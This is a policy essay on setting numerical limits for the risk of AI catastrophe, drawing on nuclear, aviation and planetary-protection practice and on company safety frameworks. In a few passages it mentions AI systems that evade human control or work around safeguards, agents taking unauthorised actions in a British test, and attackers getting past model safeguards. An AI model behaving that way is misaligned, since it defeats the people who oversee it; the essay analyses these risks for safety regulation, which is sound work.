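Few people would take a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, and the model does not show that they should, because it assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one. If people valued a lifespan by its square root, so that living four times as long were only twice as good, the break-even risk would fall to 83%. The size of the benefit affects the result more than this change does. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, and if it extended them only to 41, the risk would be 2.4%.

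The model also omits the option of waiting, because it compares launching now only with never launching. If the risk today is 20%, launching now gives an average of 1,120 years. If ten more years of safety research would reduce the risk to 10%, waiting gives a higher average of about 1,180 years, even though about 7% of people die in the meantime. Waiting is no longer worthwhile if the decade lowers the risk only to 15%. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress of this kind, and moving quickly comes out ahead in many settings. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast safety research reduces the risk. That is a factual question, unlike the choice among the limits in the table.

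Economists generally assume that extra wealth is worth less to people who are already rich, so purely financial benefits are a weaker reason to gamble. If unlimited wealth could make life only 5% better, nobody should accept more than about a 5% chance of death to get it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. So a developer and the public could agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about whether to proceed.

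In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and is shocked that it came from Bostrom, who had long been a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. But Bostrom argues from a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people who exist now. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says this is not the view he would endorse all things considered, but it may be part of a more plausible one.

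Counting future generations would change the result enormously. Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, at a hundred years each, total 10¹⁹ years of life. Giving 8.2 billion people an extra 1,360 years each adds about 10¹³ years, roughly a millionth as much. If only people alive today benefited, accepting a risk of extinction above about one in a million would lose more expected years of life than it gained. The tolerable risk would be higher if superintelligence also lengthened the lives of later generations or protected them from other causes of extinction.

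## Fields that set numerical limits without accident statistics

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is of little use if nobody can show that a technology meets it. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and space agencies have all faced this problem with too few accidents to estimate the probability from. Nuclear regulators calculate the probability of an accident from a model of the plant. Aviation authorities check how developers wrote the software rather than asking for a probability that it will fail. Space agencies have designed missions around a one in a million limit on the chance of releasing material from Mars.

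### The Reactor Safety Study

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors since 1954 without defining the term. Regulators at first imagined severe accidents and required safeguards against them, but did not estimate the remaining risk. The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 was the first to estimate it for ordinary commercial reactors, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

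The study used a method now called *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

In an invented example, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails if both its pumps fail (a 5% chance each) or if their shared power supply fails (a 0.75% chance). Both pumps fail together 0.25% of the time, so cooling fails about 1% of the time. The reactor's core therefore melts from this cause about once in 100,000 years. The calculation also shows that a second power supply would help more than a third pump.

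The government confidently announced the study's results in a press release, which put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

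Some of the errors they found made reactors look too safe. The study dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, and no analyst can prove that a tree includes every route to an accident. Other errors made reactors look too dangerous, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an emergency. Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence a core-melt rate much lower than experience alone could.

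In a January 1979 statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision.

Defenders of the study replied that it had probably exaggerated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed the study had claimed too much precision.

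Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a small loss of coolant, and operator error made it worse. The Reactor Safety Study had identified both as important contributors to the risk, as the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these dangers. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk.

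### The safety goals of 1986

Two official inquiries into Three Mile Island urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. In 1986, the NRC answered that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. This limit applies separately to the risk of prompt death in an accident, for people within a mile of the plant, and to the risk of fatal cancer, for people within ten miles. Later industry guidance puts the limits at one in two million per year for prompt death and one in 500,000 per year for fatal cancer.

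Both objectives limit individual risk, not societal risk, and count only deaths. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that no goal covered land contamination, although Chernobyl had shown how much contamination could harm society. An accident that killed nobody but forced a city to evacuate permanently would not count against either objective.

The best-known numerical limit for reactors is a one in 10,000 probability of severe core damage per reactor-year. The NRC included a version of it in a trial policy in 1983, dropped it from the final policy in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". It decided at the same time that the calculations were too uncertain to make such numbers licensing requirements. A plant that exceeds the benchmark can keep its licence, but the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same.

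In 1986 the NRC also suggested that a large release of radioactivity should have a probability below one in a million per reactor-year, but the limit was unusable because the NRC did not define "large". Its staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the NRC agreed to end the work.

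### Core melts compared with predictions

The world's reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s. At the benchmark rate of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 1.5 core melts in that time. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event. Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) counts eight by including less famous accidents.

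The way core melts are counted affects how strong the evidence against the benchmark appears. If core melts occurred independently at the benchmark rate, the chance of at least three would be 19%, which is unremarkable. The chance of at least five would be 2%, and the chance of at least eight about one in 6,000. The same tsunami caused all three core melts at Fukushima, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence against the benchmark, but treating them as one event understates how many reactors melted.

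Raju concludes that the record rules out the industry's own predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied over time and between regions. Many of those predictions are far more optimistic than the benchmark. If every reactor had a one in a million chance of a meltdown each year, the probability of even three independent meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years would be less than one in a million.

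The industry can reply that nobody predicted such a low rate for the reactors that melted down. Downer writes that after Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said those designs had little relevance to other plants. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought critics were oversimplifying when they compared the calculations with worldwide accident counts.

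The American record alone is more favourable. About a hundred reactors running for some 45 years gives about 4,500 reactor-years, with one meltdown at a large commercial plant. At the benchmark rate, 0.45 meltdowns would be expected, so one is not surprising. But one meltdown in 4,500 reactor-years is consistent with any rate between about one per 180,000 reactor-years and one per 800, so this record cannot confirm the benchmark either.

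Downer objects that if the industry treats accidents at other reactors as irrelevant because the designs differ, it must also treat those reactors' years without an accident as irrelevant. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, of several basic types and generations, and builders adapt even nominally identical ones to local earthquake and flood risks. Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied for anyone ever to test experts' claims about them against service data.

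The accident rates claimed for newer reactor designs are the hardest to test. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites the manufacturers' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for the EPR and about one in two million for the AP1000. By the 3/n rule, supporting the AP1000 figure would take 6 million reactor-years without an accident, or 15,000 years for a fleet of 400 identical reactors.

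The newer designs may well be safer, since their designers could use fault trees to find and remove weaknesses. But a plant's calculated risk can change greatly without any change to the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely. At Fukushima, the safety assessments relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could all fail together.

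Smaller accidents supply more data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that accidents costing at least $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl and now occur about once a year worldwide. This is good evidence that safety has improved, but it doesn't show how bad the worst accident could be. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider risk assessment weakest at estimating total risk and recommend supplementing it with precursors.

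### Aircraft software

Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure applies to whole systems, most of which now depend on software. Yet engineers leave software mistakes out of the calculation. They can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but software does not wear out. Any mistake in it is present in every copy and takes effect whenever certain inputs arrive.

Aviation authorities instead assign each piece of software a *development assurance level*, which depends on how much harm an error in it could do. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts. Its levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

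Many of the objectives concern *traceability*. Developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement, to catch missing features and unneeded code. At Level A, someone other than the author has to check much of the work.

Level A testing must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose software should reverse an engine's thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers need one case with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. If the programmer had forgotten to check whether the aircraft was on the ground, the third case would reveal the error, because the thrust would reverse in the air.

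None of this produces a probability, and under the standard, engineers may not convert a level into a failure rate. Still, investigators have hardly ever traced an airliner crash to code that departed from its specification. It is unclear how much the 71 objectives contributed to this record, because airliners also have backup systems, pilots and designs that change slowly.

Mistakes in the specification itself are more dangerous. In 2008 a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings in a pattern the flight-control software's designers had not anticipated. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than a hundred people.

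### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft new software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor if it had classified the activation as catastrophic.

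The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating a false sensor reading or the several other warnings it would have set off. Boeing had some evidence against its assumption about how pilots would react. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

A calculated crash rate can depend heavily on what is assumed about how crews respond to a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor gives a dangerous reading once in a million flight-hours and one crew in 1,000 fails to cope. The crash rate is then one per billion flight-hours. Crews are known to have faced the fault on three actual flights. Two crashed, and the third had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help. If two crews in three fail to cope, the crash rate is almost 700 times as high.

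MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so writing the code more carefully would not have prevented the crashes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The analysis did not prevent the second crash, which happened before the fix was ready. The FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

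### Samples from Mars

A spacecraft returning rock from Mars could in theory carry living organisms, which might then spread across the Earth. *Planetary protection* is the practice of preventing such contamination, in either direction. In 1997 a US National Research Council panel judged that significant harm from a returned sample was unlikely but that the risk was not zero. No accident record exists, because no mission has yet returned a sample from Mars.

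The one-in-a-million limit applies to the chance that a mission releases a single unsterilised particle above a certain size into the Earth's environment. NASA's planners were using this limit by the early 2000s. A European Science Foundation panel endorsed it in 2012 in advice to the European Space Agency, but lowered the size threshold from 200 nanometres to 10 because some particles that carry genes between microbes are much smaller than cells.

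Space agencies and their scientific advisers chose the one-in-a-million figure without a public vote or treaty negotiation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter but gives no probability. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, maintains the planetary protection policy that space agencies generally follow. For Martian samples, that policy calls for sealed containers and for isolating anything that has touched Mars, but it doesn't include the one-in-a-million figure either.

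Engineers argue that a mission meets the limit by working out how a seal could leak or a tiny meteoroid could damage the heat shield, much as nuclear engineers work through possible failures. The limit also influenced the design of the capsule, which NASA's engineers planned to be strong enough to hit the ground at full speed without a parachute, so that it would not need one to keep from breaking open.

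This approach lets engineers limit the risk from an organism without knowing anything about it. Nobody knows the probability that a sample contains life, or that the life would be harmful. But neither can be higher than 100%, so if the containment estimate is right, the risk of a planet-wide disaster is at most one in a million per mission. The engineers still depend on that estimate, which could be wrong, and on people following the procedures. When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA quarantined the crew for three weeks, but they had already opened their capsule in the Pacific.

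The limit remains untested. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing sample-return programme, leaving the collected samples on Mars. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028. Following the international policy would not by itself commit China to the one-in-a-million limit.

### What these fields have instead of statistics

These cases show that a field can set a useful risk number without accident statistics. But reactor and spacecraft engineers had other evidence, because they can calculate how much heat a reactor gives off after it shuts down and drop a capsule onto hard ground to see whether it breaks. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers, by contrast, have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, because that logic comes from training rather than design. For the same reason, developers could not trace a model's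 billions of numerical parameters to requirements, as they would have to do for code under DO-178C.

Engineers in these fields also assess a particular design, which then changes slowly. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed requirements. A reactor's containment building, for instance, is there in case the core-melt calculation is wrong. Martian samples are also kept behind physical barriers. A rock is just as useful to scientists in a sealed container, but an AI model is useful largely because it exchanges information with people and other computers.

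In these fields, as in AI, analysts can overlook a route to disaster or misjudge how people will behave, and several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Deliberate harm is even harder to estimate. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, although it intended to keep that risk very low by other means. Misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, and a system that evaded human control might also deliberately work around its safeguards.

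The numbers have been most useful to designers. By 1990 the nuclear industry had set a core-damage target of one in 100,000 per reactor-year for new designs, ten times stricter than the benchmark. The NRC praised the target but declined to make it a requirement.

The Reactor Safety Study did badly as public reassurance. Lewis said that the government had used it widely as propaganda, according to an American Institute of Physics article. When the NRC disowned the study's overall figure, the *MacNeil/Lehrer Report* television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described the news as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. The NRC would have had less to take back if it had presented the study from the start as a way to find a plant's weak points.

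## What a numerical limit on AI catastrophe could and could not do

In 1979 the NRC declared its overall figure for the risk of reactor accidents unreliable, but seven years later it set numerical limits on that risk. It could do this because deciding how much risk to permit does not require a reliable estimate of how large the risk is. A government could likewise set a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe before anyone can estimate that probability well. The limit's usefulness would depend on what the government wants to do with it.

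A numerical limit is hardest to use for deciding single cases, such as whether a company may release a particular model. If the limit is one in 10,000 per release and informed estimates for the model range from one in a million to one in 100, the regulator cannot tell whether the model passes. A limit can also guide the choice of capability thresholds, which requires only a rough estimate from time to time. It can place a burden of proof on developers, provided there is a rule for what happens when a developer has no convincing estimate. Finally, a society can use a limit to state how large a chance of catastrophe it is willing to run, which requires no estimate of the actual risk.

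### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting numerical limits on risk. A company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. A limit also puts different dangers in the same units, so a company is less likely to unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. And it leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to reduce risk, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

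The main objection to a numerical limit is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company that has to meet a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes one easy to defend. Setting a limit also requires deciding how much future generations count, how cautious to be and, because AI has so many uses, which of its effects a developer should answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these value judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

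"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A company would first choose a tolerable level of risk, then map the ways a model could cause the harm, and finally find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

In a hypothetical example, the limit for a deadly AI-assisted biological attack is one in 10,000 per year. Two hundred people a year would attempt one, and a model with a certain test score would give each attempt a one in a million chance of success. The yearly risk would be one in 5,000, twice the limit. Safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts would reduce it to one in 50,000. The company requires those safeguards for every model with that score, so inspectors only have to check the score and the safeguards.

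If the chance of success is really one in 100,000, the risk with safeguards is one in 5,000 and the company has put its threshold in the wrong place. The method still depends on the estimate, but people can argue about the estimate before a release is at stake, and outsiders can see which assumption matters. The method helps much less with loss of control, because nobody has a comparable count of attempts or chance of success.

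Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lax given its risk estimates, if it had good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability was very beneficial. That flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it doesn't like.

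### What companies have adopted

Companies have adopted capability thresholds but not the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. It also found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated a tolerable probability together with a severity. Some, including xAI and OpenAI, gave only a severity. xAI's was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain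 attacks, and OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The scores measure written promises, so a company with careful practices but a vague document would score badly.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) found much the same gap. Capability thresholds mostly reflect whether a model could contribute to some harm, and they often leave out external factors such as the number of attackers. Some companies treat a threshold as the point at which to stop, while others treat it as the point at which to add the next level of safeguards. Many don't include a safety margin to allow for errors in testing. These problems make it hard to tell whether two companies with similar thresholds accept similar risks.

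### The shift to marginal risk

Many companies now assess marginal risk instead, which is the risk their system adds to a baseline. This is a reasonable measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a developer is not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues recommend it for such dangers if the increase is stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they warned in 2024 that if companies included the systems they expected from competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

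Suppose five companies are each about to build a system with the same flaw, and there is a 5% chance that the flaw causes a catastrophe, whether one company builds the system or all five do. If one company stops, the other four go ahead and the risk is still 5%, so each company's marginal risk is zero. All five would meet any limit on marginal risk, but the public would still face a 5% chance of catastrophe.

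This reasoning has influenced Anthropic's policy. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

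Anthropic's earlier commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, accepts in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

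Under the new policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think that openness about such constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Only an authority with power over all five companies in the example could limit the total risk, and Anthropic recommends that third parties govern every relevant developer.

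### Who should state the limit

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds for severe AI risk before the next summit, held in France in February 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Two months after the French summit, Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that governments had still not agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate (2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*).

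Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have filled the gap with their own standards, and that AI should instead meet the established standards of safety-critical industries. They give the example of safety integrity levels, which rate how reliably a protective system works when needed. At the strictest level, the system may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. A company that estimates its own risk and sets its own limit is also deciding how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept.

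Khlaaf and Myers West insist that safety can be assessed only for a specific use, and they regard existential risk from AI as speculative. Their argument is strong for AI in a weapon or a power station, where engineers can specify the task and count failures, but it is much harder to apply to a catastrophe that affects a whole population. Their point about who should decide how much risk is acceptable applies to catastrophes as well, although deliberation may not produce one number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

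Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for AI policy. People who share this view have good grounds for opposing a numerical limit that decides single cases. Their argument has less force against a limit that only states how much risk a government will tolerate, because such a statement is not a forecast. If a government announced that it would tolerate at most a one in a million chance of extinction per year, citizens could debate whether that was too high without agreeing on the actual risk. They would also notice if the government later raised the figure. However, people might mistake the limit for the actual risk. The limit could also encourage false precision, which Ziosi and colleagues mention as a known problem with numerical risk scores. A company's guess of 0.8 in a million might look like a measurement because there was an official limit to compare it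 with.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer take nearly the opposite view from Narayanan and Kapoor in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined five company frameworks and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions. They want companies to publish numbers, even guesses, including the chance that a company overlooks a dangerous ability or fails to detect it. Critics could then challenge the guesses and see when they are very uncertain. Collman and colleagues predict that honest numbers would make continued development look reckless, and suspect that this is why companies do not publish any. That may be right, but companies might also publish none because they do not know how to calculate them.

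### Halting development instead

MIRI, a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants governments to agree to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft treaty from November 2025 that would begin with the United States and China. The treaty would limit training compute, so enforcing it would not require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Training runs above 10²² operations would need monitoring and approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above 10²⁴ would generally be illegal. European law presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above that level, starting with GPT-4.

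Inspectors would verify compliance by monitoring the hardware. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Since better methods let developers do more with the same compute, the treaty would also restrict research into them, and a technical body could revise the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could change the thresholds for up to thirty days without the two governments' approval. As a last resort, signatories could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence.

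The treaty would avoid the need to estimate each model's risk, but deciding whether to adopt it still requires a judgement about risk. A government that agreed with MIRI that catastrophe is the most likely outcome would have good reason to sign. A government that accepted the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 might not sign, because the treaty would delay medical and economic benefits and enforcing it by force would be dangerous. MIRI hopes that a halt would allow time for research into safe designs. Governments would then have to decide how safe a design must be before anyone may build it, which is what a numerical limit is supposed to specify.

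### A ban or a formality

Critics of a numerical limit can argue that it would have no effect of its own, because everything would depend on who has to prove what. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to show that a system meets a strict limit.
2. A limit can decide a case only if someone compares an estimate with it.
3. If developers must convince a sceptical regulator that they meet the limit, they will all fail, so the limit is a ban.
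4. If the regulator accepts the developer's own estimate, every developer will pass, so the limit is a formality.

The limit would also be a formality if the regulator had to prove that a developer exceeds it, because the regulator has no better way of estimating the risk.

Anthropic's experience gives the fourth premise some support. Under its old policy, crossing a capability threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified its new policy partly on the grounds that the old one had given it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. Those thresholds concerned abilities, which are easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe, so a company would probably be more tempted to understate its risk if the limit were a probability. But not every company would necessarily give in. Anthropic now promises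 to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom might object to an absurdly low figure.

The third premise depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a 1% chance of catastrophe. The formula from Ord and colleagues gives a risk of about one in 10,000, even if there would be no risk were the argument sound. The developer would meet a limit of one in 1,000 but not one in a million. A moderately strict limit would therefore ban only systems for which developers have no convincing argument. A program that only translates menus would pass easily, while a system able to run a company by itself might not. Many people who favour a limit would be content with that result.

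### Ways between the two

A regulator could ask for a range instead of a single estimate, passing a system if the whole range is below the limit and failing it if the whole range is above. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for novel catastrophes tend to have a very broad plausible range, so for many systems the limit would fall inside the range. The regulator would then have to choose which end counts. Using the top end would again make the limit something like a ban, while using the bottom end would make it something like a formality. Raman and colleagues still argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. A range would at least make it clear when a decision rested on caution instead of evidence.

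Independent estimators would remove some of the temptation to give low figures, but only if the developer did not choose them. Suppose five experts honestly put a model's risk at one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10, and the limit is one in 2,000. A company that can choose its expert can pass without anyone lying. If the regulator uses the median, one in 1,000, the company fails. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many supposedly external audits of AI, the developer picks and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication. They list remedies that others have proposed, such as pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

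Anthropic has adopted some safeguards for independent review. Its policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their criticism. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review, according to Anthropic's record of changes. But unless the Trust requests one, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

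Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much AI helps with planning, while others judge how much it helps with obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing a pathogen. No single assessor could then easily push the overall estimate below the limit. Shared mistakes would still matter, because if all five estimates were half their correct values, multiplying them would give a result too low by a factor of 32.

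Milder consequences, such as having to run more tests rather than stop, would also give a company less reason to hide that it had exceeded a limit. But more tests would not make a dangerous system safer, so at some point a regulator still needs the power to stop the developer.

The most practical compromise may be to limit countable events that precede a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators did this when they adopted a benchmark for core melts, which are easier to estimate than deaths from radiation. For AI, a regulator could limit how often agents take unauthorised actions in a standard test. The agents in the British test of July 2026 would clearly have exceeded a limit of one in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts with no unauthorised actions to support a rate that low, which is feasible if the test is short.

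A regulator could also limit how often people get past a model's safeguards. None of the twelve company frameworks had a measurable limit of this kind, such as a success rate below 1%. Even a 1% rate would be too high, because a persistent attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so testers would need to keep changing their own methods.

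Some developers could meet such limits and others would visibly fail, so the limits would be neither a ban nor a formality. But nobody knows how much they would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can calculate what happens after a core melts, using factors such as the strength of the containment building and the direction of the wind.

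## Which rules and institutions carry over to frontier AI

Regulators of aviation, radiation and drinking water set numerical limits, but they also license operators, inspect them, collect reports of near misses and revise old rules. Some of these practices depend on conditions that an AI catastrophe lacks: frequent and observable harm, an accident record, identifiable exposed people and something physical to measure. Each practice needs a separate check because it may still work without a condition that numerical limits require.

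### Approval before operation

A company needs a licence before it may build, run or dismantle a nuclear reactor, as Özcan describes. The operator has to prove that its plant is safe enough, so a plant whose risk nobody can estimate stays closed.

A reactor operator proves safety with physical measurements and, to some extent, the accident record of similar plants. An AI developer has neither for a catastrophe affecting the whole population. It can still argue that its model lacks an ability that a catastrophe would require, or let outsiders test whether its safeguards work. The regulator would then have to judge the quality of an argument instead of comparing a rate with a limit.

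Approval would also have to come earlier than in aviation. An airliner puts passengers at risk only once it carries them, but a developer's own staff and agents use a model before its release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, where no regulator can see them. A licence to sell the model would come too late to prevent a loss of control during that time.

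*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before the US Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a nuclear licence because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before companies use them even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In Europe, developers can release a model without permission. They assess the risk themselves, following the code of practice if they have signed it, and the European Commission can order a model off the market after release.

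A power to block models is much weaker than a licence if the government has to make the case for blocking them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. But under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill*, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, on overriding state laws.

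A month later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of progress. Parekh explains that the government or licensed third parties would do the testing and could block internal training as well as releases.

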